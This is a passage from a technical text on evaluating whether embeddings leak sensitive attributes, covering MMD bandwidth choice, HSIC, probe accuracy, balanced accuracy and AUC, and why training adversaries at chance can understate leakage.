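A sender cannot use a high p-value as proof that the groups are the same. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops tests that start from the assumption that the distributions differ by at least some margin and reject it only if the data show that they are closer. This puts the burden of proof on the sender, where it belongs, but someone has to choose the margin. In the two-group example, a margin of 0.01 in squared MMD would be demanding at bandwidth 1, but at bandwidth 10 even the original, leaky embeddings would satisfy it.

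### Choosing the bandwidth

Gretton and colleagues set the bandwidth to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. They describe this as a heuristic compromise between bandwidths that are too small and too large. In the two-group example, the median distance is about 1.07, which gives a squared MMD of 0.177. Dividing the encoder's output by 10 also divides the median distance by 10, so squared MMD stays at 0.177. An encoder therefore can't lower its squared MMD by shrinking the embeddings.

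Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use a related rule that sets σ² to the mean squared distance between points. In the example, this gives a bandwidth of 1.58 and a squared MMD of 0.157. The rule also corrects for rescaling, but a few extreme embeddings can raise the mean a lot while barely changing the median.

Neither rule helps if the groups differ at a much smaller or larger scale than the typical distance between people, which is common when embeddings have many coordinates. Suppose we add 767 coordinates of random noise to the embedding in the example, each with variance 1 and the same distribution in both groups. The noise doesn't change the accuracy of the best classifier, which is still 69.1 percent. But it raises the median distance to about 39, and squared MMD at that bandwidth falls to 0.0004. With 100 people per group, the biased estimate would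 average 0.008 even if the groups did not differ at all, and a permutation test would miss the real difference more than half the time. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) shows analytically that, for a fixed difference between the group means, squared MMD at the median bandwidth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of coordinates.

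The median bandwidth also makes MMD much more sensitive to differences between the group means than to differences in how the coordinates vary together. When the bandwidth is large compared with the relevant distances, squared MMD is approximately the squared difference between the group means divided by σ². In the two-group example at bandwidth 10, this approximation gives 0.01, close to the exact value of 0.0097.

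Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, measured how well maximum mean discrepancy detects changes in real embeddings of music, audio and images, with 128 to 2,048 coordinates. They drew two samples of 780 embeddings from the same collection, altered one in a known way and ran a permutation test. At the median bandwidth, the test detected a small shift of the mean in all 20 runs. When they rotated the embeddings around their mean, which leaves the mean and the total variance unchanged, it detected the change in only 1 to 4 of 20 runs. The rotation moved the distribution at least as far as the shift did, by a standard measure of distance between distributions.

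For music and audio, the test detected the rotation in at least 18 of 20 runs with much narrower bandwidths, where σ² was 0.05 to 0.1 times the median squared distance. With σ² at 0.01 times the median, it missed the shift of the mean in most runs. For images, no single Gaussian bandwidth worked well at this sample size, but with 10,000 embeddings per sample, the test detected the rotation every time using the median bandwidth.

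These changes were artificial, not differences between men and women or between age groups, so we can't use the results to estimate how often MMD misses real leakage. But a similar miss is plausible in practice, because a removal method that only makes the group averages equal would leave differences like the rotation behind. An evaluator using the median bandwidth on several hundred people could then easily conclude that the method had worked.

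Mixtures of bandwidths reduce this risk by covering several scales at once. Saillenfest and Lemberger sum five Gaussian kernels, with bandwidths from one eighth of their mean-based value to twice that value. Deka and Sutherland use a grid of bandwidths during training, because an encoder trained against one bandwidth could leave information undetected at a very different scale. But Saillenfest and Lemberger got similar results with a single kernel, and using more than two added little.

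A mixture of kernels makes the units of MMD even less standard. In the two-group example, adding the five kernels gives a squared MMD of 0.57, while averaging them gives 0.11. An evaluator who tries several bandwidths separately and reports the largest value also has to try them all and take the largest value for every shuffle in the permutation test, or the extra attempts will produce too many false alarms. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski tested an existing method that combines many kernels with a proper correction. It detected the rotation in at least 90 percent of runs in every collection, but took about 16 times as long as a test with one kernel.

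### More than two groups, and continuous attributes

If S has more than two values, such as five racial groups, the simplest approach is to compute MMD for each pair of groups. Saillenfest and Lemberger add up the squared MMDs. This total tends to grow with the number of groups because there are more pairs to add, and five groups already form ten. It also doesn't show whether one group differs from the other four or all five differ a little. Reporting the MMD for each pair separately avoids both problems.

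Age and income have too many values for a direct comparison between groups. Splitting age at 65 ignores any difference between people aged 20 and 60, and a sample may contain only one person with any exact income. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (Kong, Kim and Kim, 2025) compares the embeddings of people with each value of S to the embeddings of everyone, then averages the distance over all values. It estimates the distribution for a given age by giving more weight to people of similar ages. This average is on a different scale from MMD between groups. For two groups of equal size, each group's MMD from the pooled population is half the MMD between the groups, so a squared MMD of 0.177 between the groups corresponds to 0.044 on this scale.

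The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) works with any kind of attribute. It uses one kernel for embeddings and another for S, such as a Gaussian kernel on age. Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó (2026), in *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation*, describe it as an MMD between two distributions of pairs, one matching each embedding with the same person's value of S and the other pairing embeddings and values of S at random. HSIC is zero if Z and S are independent, because random pairing then leaves the distribution unchanged. With characteristic kernels, it is zero only if they are independent.

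For two groups, HSIC is squared MMD multiplied by a factor that depends on the group sizes, as *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2018) shows. The exact factor depends on the kernel for S. If that kernel is 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise, and the groups make up shares p₀ and p₁ of the population, then

HSIC = 2 p₀² p₁² × MMD².

In the two-group example at bandwidth 1, HSIC is 0.022 when the groups are equal in size but 0.0029 when one group makes up only 10 percent of the population, even though their members are just as easy to tell apart. HSIC measures dependence across the whole population, so it can understate the exposure of a small minority. MMD between the groups avoids this problem because it does not depend on their relative sizes.

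### Which two samples?

A low MMD is evidence about leakage only if the two samples are the embeddings of different groups, but some researchers compute MMD between other samples. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do, August 2026) examines models that generate images from two embeddings, one for content (what the image shows) and one for style. Developers want the style embedding to contain no information about content, so that they can combine any style with any content. During training, they push the pooled style embeddings of all images towards a fixed distribution, the prior, which is usually a standard normal. They then take a small MMD between the pooled embeddings and the prior as a sign that the style embedding contains no information about content.

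Bach and colleagues tested this with one such model and four simpler ones, all trained on pictures of handwritten digits. In four of the five, squared MMD between the pooled embeddings and the prior was between 0.0002 and 0.0013. A linear probe still identified the digit with 74 to 100 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The fifth model had a higher MMD, 0.0576, and a probe accuracy of 93 percent. The researchers averaged over seven bandwidths from 0.5 to 50 because a single median bandwidth gave values near zero whether or not the distributions matched.

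The study shows that MMD from a prior cannot replace MMD between groups. It does not show that MMD between groups misses leakage that a linear probe can find, because it measured MMD from a prior and its label was the digit, not a sensitive attribute. Suppose a population's one-dimensional embeddings follow a standard normal distribution, with all the negative values belonging to group 0 and all the positive values to group 1. The MMD between the pooled embeddings and a standard normal prior is exactly zero, but the sign of each embedding reveals the person's group. The squared MMD between the groups at bandwidth 1 is 0.77. Bach and colleagues prove the same point for any number of classes and every measure of distance from the prior, so a better kernel would not help.

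Comparing each group separately with the prior helps because the MMD between two groups cannot exceed the sum of their MMDs from the prior (the triangle inequality). In the researchers' main model, the average squared MMD between a single digit's embeddings and the prior was 21 times the value for the pooled embeddings. When they trained the model to reduce these separate distances, the probe's accuracy fell from 100 to 43 percent, while the pooled value only rose from 0.0013 to 0.0015.

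## Probe accuracy and the right level for chance

A probe's accuracy is easier to interpret than a squared MMD of 0.177, because it is the share of people whose group someone could guess correctly from their embeddings. But the same accuracy of 76 percent can occur when the embeddings reveal nothing about group and when they reveal a great deal. To tell which is true, a reader needs to know how the evaluator split the training and test data, and how accurate a classifier could be without the embeddings.

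### Training and testing a probe

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the removal method, so that neither the encoder nor any later editing of the embeddings changes again.
2. Compute the embeddings in exactly the form that recipients will get.
3. Divide the people into a training set and a test set, with nobody in both.
4. Train a new classifier on the training set to predict S from Z.
5. Run it on the test set and compare its score with chance, the score of a classifier that cannot see Z.

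The hospital study by Liu and colleagues illustrates the first two steps. They used a training adversary to remove recorded race from one vector, which the language model computes at the last word fragment before it starts writing a summary. After 1,200 training steps, a small neural network trained as a probe predicted race from this vector with 20.6 percent accuracy, where chance was 20 percent. After another 800 steps with the same settings, accuracy was 22.8 percent, so a test of the earlier version would have understated how well race could be predicted from the later one. At step 1,200, probes could still predict race with 27 to 33 percent accuracy from vectors averaged over the whole input, depending on the layer and the probe. A hospital that tested only the last-fragment vectors and then shared the averages would have missed this remaining information about race.

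*TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) shows why step 4 needs a new classifier. The method trains face-recognition embeddings against a classifier to remove gender information. In one variant, that classifier's balanced accuracy was at most 51.8 percent at the end of training, close to the chance level of 50 percent. A new classifier trained on the finished embeddings reached at least 62.2 percent.

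### Several recordings of one person

Many datasets contain several photographs, scans or recordings of each person. If the evaluator splits these at random into training and test sets, most people end up in both, and a probe can succeed by identifying a person and reusing their label from training.

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four people, each recorded ten times. Of the two healthy people, one always walks at 1.0 metres per second and the other at 0.4. The two people with Parkinson's disease always walk at 0.6 and 0.2. With a random split of the recordings, a classifier learns that whoever walks at 0.4 metres per second is healthy, and it is right every time. Its accuracy on people it has never seen is about 50 percent.

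They found the same effect in real data from the phone sensors of 30 people, where the task was to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. The error rate was about 2 percent when they split the data by recording and at least 7 percent when they split it by person. They also reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, and 28 had split their data by recording.

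In a test for leakage, this mistake makes embeddings seem to leak more than they do. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* reports that a probe predicted gender from one audio encoder's embeddings with 100 percent balanced accuracy. The data were 100 short clips of three men and two women, split by clip, and the author notes that the result applies only to these speakers. A probe that could tell the five voices apart would also have perfectly predicted any other label assigned by speaker, even one chosen by coin toss.

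*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* turns this observation into a permutation test. The evaluator shuffles the labels between people, keeping all of one person's recordings under the same label, and retrains the classifier. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the real attribute, so average accuracy above chance means the classifier is recognising individuals. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* applied this check to recordings of children's movements. When the data were split by recording, a classifier could identify every child, and its accuracy on the shuffled diagnoses stayed above 50 percent.

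Face embeddings need particular care because they are designed to recognise people. Öztürk and colleagues point out that an attacker who already has a labelled embedding of someone can match a new embedding to it, so removing sensitive information can protect only people whose labels the attacker lacks. They trained their probes on one collection of photographs and tested them on two others, after excluding from those two 556 people whose names also appeared in the first.

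Testing a probe on new people does not solve every problem, as M. A. Little argues in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, a reply to Saeb and colleagues. If all the women in a dataset used one type of microphone and all the men another, a probe could predict the sex of new people in that dataset by recognising the microphone, but fail on other datasets. Testing on a second dataset would expose this. However, a probe can also do badly on a second dataset because the photographs look different, and so understate leakage. Öztürk and colleagues therefore trained additional probes on the test collections. For the embeddings that hid the attribute well and still worked for recognising faces, this changed the highest balanced accuracy by at most 3.5 percent.

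### An accuracy that hides leakage

The simplest chance level is the majority rate, the accuracy of always guessing the most common group. Embeddings can contain substantial information about S even when a probe does no better than this rate.

Suppose 24 percent of people belong to a minority, and each embedding has one of two values, "high" or "low". Half of all people have the value "high", and 45 percent of them belong to the minority. Of the other half, only 3 percent do. In a population of 1,000, the numbers are:

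| Value of Z | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| high | 225 | 275 |
| low | 15 | 485 |

The most accurate classifier guesses the more common group at each value. The majority group is more common in both rows, so the classifier guesses it for everyone and is right for 760 people, which makes its accuracy equal to the majority rate of 76 percent. Yet someone looking for members of the minority could ignore the "low" half of the population and still find 225 of the 240.

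Accuracy misses this leakage because the best guess is still "majority" unless an embedding makes minority membership more likely than not. The smaller the minority, the more leakage can go unnoticed. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 belong to it, and all 50 share an embedding value with 50 others. No classifier using the embedding can be more than 95 percent accurate, which is the accuracy of guessing "majority" for everyone. But guessing "minority" for those 100 people and "majority" for the rest is right for all 50 members of the minority and 900 of the other 950 people, which gives a balanced accuracy of 97 percent.

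Published results can have the same ambiguity. Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti (2021), in *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers*, trained new classifiers to predict gender from embeddings of the Adult census data. With their own removal method, the accuracy was 67.38 percent in all five runs, which they describe as almost no leakage. They print the baseline as 67.83 percent, but the differences they report imply about 67.4, so they probably swapped two digits. The classifier probably guessed "male" for everyone in every run. Perfect removal would produce this result, but so could embeddings from which another classifier could predict gender with a balanced accuracy of almost 76 percent.

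### Measures that allow for group size

Balanced accuracy gives each group the same weight, regardless of its size. In the 24 percent example, a classifier that guesses "minority" for everyone with the value "high" is right for 93.8 percent of the minority and 63.8 percent of the majority. Its balanced accuracy is the average, 78.8 percent. Chance level is 50 percent for two groups and 20 percent for five, whatever their sizes.

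Balanced accuracy can miss leakage if the probe was trained to maximize ordinary accuracy. Such a probe may assign everyone to the majority group, which makes it right for all of one group and none of the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50 percent. The usual remedy is to give errors on the smaller group more weight during training. Öztürk and colleagues trained a deep network without such weights and without rescaling its inputs, and it assigned every test photograph to the majority group.

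AUC avoids this problem because it depends on how the probe's scores rank pairs of people, one from each group, rather than on the probe's guesses. In the example, the minority member has the value "high" and the majority member "low" in 59.8 percent of pairs. The two have the same value in another 37.9 percent, and each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.598 + 0.379/2, or 0.79.

AUC and balanced accuracy match here only because the embedding has two values. For the two overlapping normal distributions in the MMD example, the best balanced accuracy is 69 percent but the AUC is 0.76. An AUC from one paper therefore cannot be compared with a balanced accuracy from another.

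A probe that outputs probabilities also gives an estimate of usable information in bits. Öztürk and colleagues prove that, on average, this estimate cannot exceed the mutual information between Z and S. In the 24 percent example, the uncertainty about S without the embedding is 0.795 bits. A probe that outputs a 45 percent probability for "high" and 3 percent for "low" has an average loss of 0.594 bits. The estimate is the difference, about 0.20 bits, or a quarter of the uncertainty. Unlike the other two measures, this estimate depends on the group sizes. If the evaluator resampled the same embeddings to make the groups equal, it would rise to 0.29 bits.

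Evaluators used to rely mainly on accuracy. In *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* (2022), Cerrato, Vallenas Coronel and colleagues compared several removal methods by the absolute difference between a probe's accuracy and the majority rate, as earlier papers had done. They also computed AUC, which they believed nobody had used for this purpose before, and by that measure the methods had removed very little sensitive information. Some of the apparent progress in earlier papers may therefore have come from probes that had switched to guessing the majority class.

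AUC has since become standard. He and colleagues call it the common measure of attribute inference, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports the AUC of a linear probe on a test set with balanced groups.

### Making the groups equal

Evaluators can also remove the effect of group size by testing on equal numbers from each group. Liu and colleagues had good reason to do this, because their hospital's records labeled 72 percent of stays "White" and only 3 percent "Asian". A probe trained to maximize accuracy on these data would predict "Asian" instead of "White" only for an embedding at least 22 times as common among Asian patients as among white patients.

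The training set therefore had 4,000 records from each of five recorded race groups, and the test set had 500 from each, with no patient in both sets. A linear probe predicted race from the last-fragment vector with 23.0 percent accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and 20.3 percent after 1,200 steps with the adversary.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the second figure ran from 18.8 to 21.9 percent. Liu and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly resampling patients rather than records, because several records of one patient are not independent. The interval includes chance and accuracies nearly two points above it, so the result shows that this probe can extract at most a little information about race from the vector.

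Recorded gender was much harder to remove. The two groups were equal in size, so chance was 50 percent. The adversary only lowered the probe's accuracy on the last-fragment vector from 76.9 to 70.0 percent, and accuracy on the averaged vectors stayed above 99 percent. This is not surprising, since the dataset's creators had kept only notes with a section stating the patient's sex.

Accuracy on groups of equal size does not measure how confident a recipient could be about a real person. In the 24 percent example, if we made the groups equal in size, 72 percent of people with the value "high" would belong to the minority, compared with 45 percent in the real population.

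### Scores below chance

Cerrato and colleagues found that probes scored below the majority rate on embeddings from one method, the variational fair autoencoder. They counted the shortfall as leakage, on the grounds that someone could reverse the probe's guesses and do better than chance. This argument works when the groups are equal and chance is 50 percent, but it usually fails against a majority rate. Three classifiers for the 24 percent example show the problem:

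| Classifier | Accuracy | Difference from majority rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses "majority" | 76% | 0 points | 50% |
| Guesses "minority" for "high" | 71% | 5 points | 79% |
| Guesses "minority" for a random 24% of people | 63.5% | 12.5 points | 50% |

The third classifier ignores the embedding, yet its accuracy differs most from the majority rate. Reversing its guesses would give an accuracy of 36.5 percent, far below the majority rate of 76 percent. Reversal would beat the majority rate only if a classifier's accuracy were below 24 percent.

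With five equal groups, chance is 20 percent. If a probe is right 17 percent of the time, someone who excludes its guess and picks one of the other four groups at random is right 20.75 percent of the time, less than one point above chance. Liu and colleagues report the absolute difference from chance, which treats 17 and 23 percent as equally bad, although following the guesses of a 23 percent probe gains three points.

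Taking the absolute value also turns random variation into apparent leakage. With two equal groups, 100 test people and embeddings that are independent of S, a probe's accuracy differs from 50 percent by about 4 points on average. With 2,500 people, the average difference is still 0.8 points. It is better to report the accuracy itself, along with chance and a confidence interval. Öztürk and colleagues count any balanced accuracy below chance as chance. This is reasonable for a small shortfall, but such a score is not evidence that the information was removed. After one removal method, a linear probe predicted gender with 48.0 percent balanced accuracy, while a neural network reached 96.0 percent on the same embeddings.

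A score far below chance usually points to a mistake in the test. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) cites a case in which the evaluator tests on one person at a time and trains on everyone else. Suppose there are 50 men and 50 women, and the classifier always guesses the more common group in its training data. When the evaluator leaves out a man, 49 men and 50 women remain, so the classifier guesses "woman". It likewise guesses "man" for every woman, so its accuracy is zero. An evaluator who measured leakage as the absolute difference from 50 percent would report the largest possible leakage, even though the classifier ignored the embeddings. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels would reveal the mistake, because the accuracy would still be zero.

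Readings in bits can also fall below zero. In the 24 percent example, an overconfident probe might output a 90 percent probability of minority membership for "high" and 1 percent for "low". Its reading would be −0.26 bits, but its AUC would still be 0.79 because it ranks people in the same order. The negative value means the probabilities are badly calibrated, and the evaluator can correct them using a separate set of people.

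### A few people fully exposed

All these measures average over many people, so they can miss severe leakage that affects only a few. Suppose S is an illness that 1,000 people have and 1,000 do not. Twenty of the ill people (2 percent) have an embedding value that nobody else has. The embeddings of the other 1,980 people reveal nothing more about who is ill.

The best classifier identifies those 20 and guesses "healthy" for everyone else, so it is right for 1,020 of the 2,000 people. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are both 51 percent, the AUC is 0.51 and the mutual information is about 0.01 bits. With 2,500 test people, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 2 points on either side, so the evaluator could easily conclude that the embeddings were safe, even though they completely reveal the health status of 20 people.

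An evaluator can look for this kind of exposure by checking the people with the highest scores separately. The probability that the 20 highest scores would all belong to ill people by chance is about one in a million. The evaluator can also usefully report the share of the group that the probe can identify without wrongly including anyone else, which is 2 percent here. But the probe has to learn the revealing value from other people in its training set, so it could not learn to recognise any of the 20 if each had a different revealing value.

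## How the strength of the probe changes the answer

Two evaluators who test the same embeddings on the same people can reach opposite conclusions if they train different classifiers. For example, Öztürk and colleagues trained a neural network that recovered gender from face embeddings on which their linear probe had failed. The neural network's success settles whether those embeddings contain gender information, because a probe that succeeds is much stronger evidence than one that fails.

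### What success and failure establish

Suppose the embedding Z is independent of the sensitive attribute S, and S has two values. A trained probe is a fixed function of Z, so its predictions are independent of S too. If it predicts "group 1" for 70 percent of group 1, it also does so for 70 percent of group 0. It is then right for 70 percent of group 1 and 30 percent of group 0, so its balanced accuracy is 50 percent. The same holds for any other percentage. Therefore, if a probe's balanced accuracy on test data exceeds 50 percent by more than sampling error can explain, Z and S must be dependent. This holds for any kind of probe, however long the evaluator searched for it, provided the search didn't use the test data.

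A balanced accuracy of 50 percent shows only that TV is at least zero, which is true of any embedding. The embedding may contain no sensitive information, but it is also possible that the classifier can't express the pattern, or that the evaluator gave it too few examples or stopped training too early.

For probes that output probabilities, Öztürk and colleagues give an exact expression for what a probe misses:

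I(Z;S) = (uncertainty about S − the probe's average loss) + gap.

The part in brackets is the probe's reading in bits. The gap measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the correct ones, and it is zero only if they are correct for practically every embedding. In the earlier example with a 24 percent minority, the well-calibrated probe had a reading of 0.20 bits and a gap of zero, while the overconfident probe had a reading of −0.26 bits and a gap of 0.46 bits. We can calculate these gaps because we made up the example and know the correct probabilities. Nobody knows them for real embeddings, so an evaluator with a reading of zero can't tell whether the gap is also zero or as large as 1 bit.

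### Why a training adversary at chance proves little

An adversary used in training is also a probe, but the encoder has been trained for thousands of steps to make it fail. Suppose the embedding is a single number, −1 for everyone in group 0 and +1 for everyone in group 1, and the adversary has learned to guess group 1 for positive numbers. The encoder can swap the signs, which makes the adversary wrong every time. The adversary then learns the new rule, the encoder swaps the signs again, and over many rounds the adversary's accuracy averages about 50 percent, even though a new classifier trained on the current embeddings at any point would be right for everyone.

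Real encoders change more gradually and have hundreds of coordinates, but the adversary still has to adapt as the encoder changes. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) measured how much information this can leave behind. The encoder was a small network that read a tweet word by word and produced an embedding. A task classifier used the embedding to predict either whether the tweet had contained a positive or negative emoji or whether it had mentioned another user. An adversary with one hidden layer tried to predict the author's race, gender or age group from the same embedding. During training, the adversary learned in the usual way, while the encoder received the adversary's corrections with their sign reversed, so it changed in the direction that made the adversary worse.

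They balanced the data so that chance accuracy was 50 percent for every attribute. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. The table gives accuracies in percent. The "direct" column gives the accuracy of a network trained from the start to predict the attribute from the text.

| Task | Attribute | Direct | Probe, no adversary in training | Probe, after adversarial training |
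|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment | Race | 83.9 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 83.9 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

At the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was within 4 points of 50 percent in every row. In the first row, its accuracy was 49.0 percent, while the new probe reached 56.0 percent on the same 10,000 test tweets, where sampling error is about ±1 point. The adversary's accuracy is most misleading in the gender row. Someone who trusted it would conclude that training had removed nearly all of the 10 points of leakage, when it had removed 1.6.

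These tests favoured the encoder because the probe was trained on the same tweets as the encoder. When the probe was trained on 166,000 tweets outside the encoder's training set, its accuracy for race rose from 56.0 to 59.7 percent.

Two features of the data limit what we can conclude about people from the figures. An earlier model had estimated the race labels from users' locations and words, so the probe was partly detecting dialect. The gender and age data came from only 436 people, with up to 1,000 tweets each. If the same people wrote training and test tweets, the probe could have gained some accuracy by recognising them. Neither point explains why the probe did better than an adversary with the same architecture and data.

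Elazar and Goldberg checked whether overfitting explained the leakage, since the encoder might have completely removed race from its training tweets and failed only on new ones. They trained probes on 90 percent of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10 percent. The probes were 58.1 to 64.3 percent accurate across the four combinations, so the encoder had not completely removed the attributes even from the tweets it was trained on.

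They also tried stronger adversaries. For emoji sentiment and race, enlarging the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to between 500 and 8,000 was no improvement, as probes trained afterward still reached 56.2 to 58.1 percent accuracy. Tripling the weight of the adversary's loss gave 60.2 percent. Training against two adversaries at once gave 57.4 percent and against five gave 54.8, but with ten the encoder failed to learn the task. Differences of about a point could be chance. Some changes helped more with gender and age, but none brought every attribute to 50 percent. The 300-unit adversary was evidently large enough to use the information, since a probe of the same size did so once the embeddings had stopped changing.

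The leftover information was concentrated in certain tweets. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment ten times from different random starting points and trained a probe each time. At least nine of the ten probes agreed on 946 test tweets, and they were right on 776 of these (82 percent). These tweets tended to contain rarer words than tweets on which the probes split evenly. The encoder probably saw the rare words too few times in training to learn to hide what they reveal. The average accuracy of 56 percent therefore understates the exposure of someone who writes in a distinctive dialect.

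Öztürk and colleagues updated their training classifier on a mixture of current embeddings and embeddings stored from the most recent 256 batches. This was meant to keep the classifier from forgetting earlier patterns, so that the encoder could not evade it by returning to one. In their tests, the stored batches did not improve face recognition at the same level of gender leakage.

### The same network after rescaling

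A new probe can fail for the same reason as the adversary if the evaluator copies the adversary's setup too closely. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) found this in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* when they compared removal methods on the Adult census data. They examined two adversarial methods whose inventors had reported removing gender almost perfectly with little loss of task accuracy. One trains the encoder to make the adversary as uncertain as possible, and the other learns which parts of the embedding to suppress.

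Gupta and colleagues trained a new classifier with the adversary's architecture, a single hidden layer of 50 units, on the eight-number embeddings. It predicted gender no better than the majority rate of about 68 percent. They then applied standard scaling, which subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its standard deviation. A classifier of the same kind, trained on the scaled embeddings, predicted gender easily. Scaling adds no information about gender, since anyone can reverse it. Many analysts routinely scale data before training a classifier, so a recipient could expose gender without meaning to.

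To see how scaling can make such a difference, suppose a coordinate averages 0.7000 in one group and 0.7001 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.00002 within each group. A cut-off halfway between the averages would classify 99.4 percent of people correctly. But a linear classifier needs a weight of 20,000 on this coordinate to give an average member of either group even a 73 percent probability of belonging to their own group. Training usually starts with weights below 1 and changes them in small steps, so it would make almost no progress. After scaling, the group averages are nearly two units apart, and a weight of about 1 is enough to give the same probability.

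Scale only partly explains the results for these embeddings. Gupta and colleagues also trained one of the methods against an adversary that rescaled its inputs at every step, and a later classifier could still predict gender after standard scaling. They conclude that such methods may hide the attribute from the adversary without removing it. They also point to a flaw in the objective. The adversary's success gives a lower bound on the mutual information between Z and S, and the encoder is trained to reduce that bound, which can fall from 0.5 bits to zero without any change in the mutual information.

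Öztürk and colleagues got a similar result with face embeddings. They tested a variant of their method that applied the penalty to a copy of the embedding with random noise added, while the stored embedding had no noise. With a strong penalty, their unweighted deep network guessed the majority group for everyone, but their standard neural-network probe, with rescaled inputs and class weights, reached 70.4 percent balanced accuracy for gender on the same embeddings. An encoder can satisfy such a penalty by making everyone's embeddings so similar that the noise hides the differences. If two groups' averages are 0.1 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best classifier of the noisy copy is right 52 percent of the time, even though the two groups may not overlap at all without the noise.

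### Networks that cannot lose information

Even a perfect adversary could not make some encoders remove anything. Cerrato and colleagues prove a theorem about deterministic networks, which always give the same output for the same input. Each layer of such a network computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants and applies an activation function to each result. If every layer is one-to-one, meaning that no two inputs share an output, then

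I(Z;S) = I(X;S)

at every layer, where X is the original data. The embedding has exactly as much information about S as the data had before encoding.

The proof relies on the fact that a one-to-one function can be undone. Someone who knew the network could in principle recover X from Z, so Z contains all the information about S that X does. It cannot contain more, because the network computed Z from X alone. Cerrato and colleagues write the argument in terms of entropy. X and Z have the same entropy, both alone and jointly with S, so they have the same mutual information with S.

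The theorem explicitly requires only the activation function to be one-to-one. Common activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, which squeeze any number into a fixed range, meet this condition. But the weighted sums have to be one-to-one as well. Take two yes-or-no columns coded as 0 and 1. If a unit adds them with weights of 1, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give 1, and no later step can separate them. With weights of 1 and 1.001, the sums are 1 and 1.001, and tanh turns them into 0.7616 and 0.7620, a tiny difference that still identifies the input. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights that give exact ties, so the theorem usually holds for data with a limited number of possible values, even when the embedding has fewer coordinates than the data. With continuous data, a layer that has fewer outputs than inputs always merges some inputs, so the theorem may not apply.

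Deterministic encoders can therefore remove S if they merge the right inputs, as the sign-reversing encoder in Balunović and colleagues' example did.

There are several ways around the theorem:

- ReLU, a very common activation function, replaces every negative number with zero. Inputs of −1 and −5 give the same output, so the difference between them is lost.
- Random noise makes the output uncertain. If the embedding is 0 in one group and 0.01 in the other, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduces the best possible accuracy from 100 to 50.2 percent.
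- Coarse rounding, or quantisation, merges nearby values. An embedding made of a few zeros and ones has room for only a few distinct values, so many people have to share each one.
- Computers store numbers with finite precision. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of any number above about 17 is exactly 1, although in theory it never reaches 1.

An encoder that can merge inputs will not necessarily merge the ones that reveal S. Cerrato and colleagues mention a further obstacle for data with a limited number of possible values. For such data, the mutual information changes only when the encoder merges or separates whole values. Training works by making small changes that improve the objective, but here most small changes don't affect it.

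The theorem also concerns total information, not the information a particular recipient can extract, so a probe might still fail on every one-to-one embedding. To see how much of the information ordinary machine-learning tools could find, Cerrato and colleagues tested eight removal methods on six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit records, a bank's marketing records, and census records from Alaska and Hawaii. They chose these two states because race depended on the other columns in a way that a linear model captured poorly. For each method and dataset, they made 15 random splits into training and test data and varied the weight on removal from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

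The experiment used automated model search instead of a fixed probe. This software tries many types of classifier, settings and ways of preparing the data, and keeps the best combination. The search ran from scratch on every set of embeddings, and its chosen classifier was then scored on the held-out people. The experiment trained about 225,000 models for the removal methods and about 110,000 for the search.

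With a high weight on removal, the search approached chance on embeddings from the four methods that used random noise or coarse rounding. It stayed well above chance at many or all weights on embeddings from the four deterministic, unrounded methods. These four methods included a training adversary, an MMD penalty and the 2013 prototype method. The prototype method is harder to classify because its original description involves random assignment to prototypes, but the software package that Cerrato and colleagues used returned the same continuous numbers every time.

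The division fits the theorem, but the theorem may not fully explain it. When the weight on removal is 1, the objective ignores the task, so an encoder can bring accuracy on S down to chance by giving everyone the same embedding. The deterministic models also tended to predict the task more accurately than the models with random noise, so they may have kept more information of every kind. The most informative comparison is between two versions of one method that uses zeros and ones, with and without randomness. Both approached chance, which suggests that coarse rounding is enough without noise. Cerrato and colleagues also replaced tanh with ReLU in the adversarial method. The theorem doesn't cover the resulting network, but the model search still recovered S, with roughly the same accuracy at every weight on removal.

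### Taking the strongest of several probes

An evaluator who doesn't know which classifier a recipient will use can train several and report the best. Öztürk and colleagues define leakage this way in *TEMPER*, where they compare their own removal method and ten earlier ones on embeddings from a face-recognition network. They trained four kinds of probe on labelled embeddings from a collection of 3.1 million photographs of 8,631 people:

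- logistic regression, which is linear;
- a neural network with four hidden layers;
- a support vector classifier, which draws a curved boundary between the groups;
- a nearest-neighbour vote, which gives each new face the most common label among the 1, 11 or 51 most similar training faces.

The probes shared no parameters with the classifiers used in training, and the reading is the highest balanced accuracy any probe achieved on unseen people.

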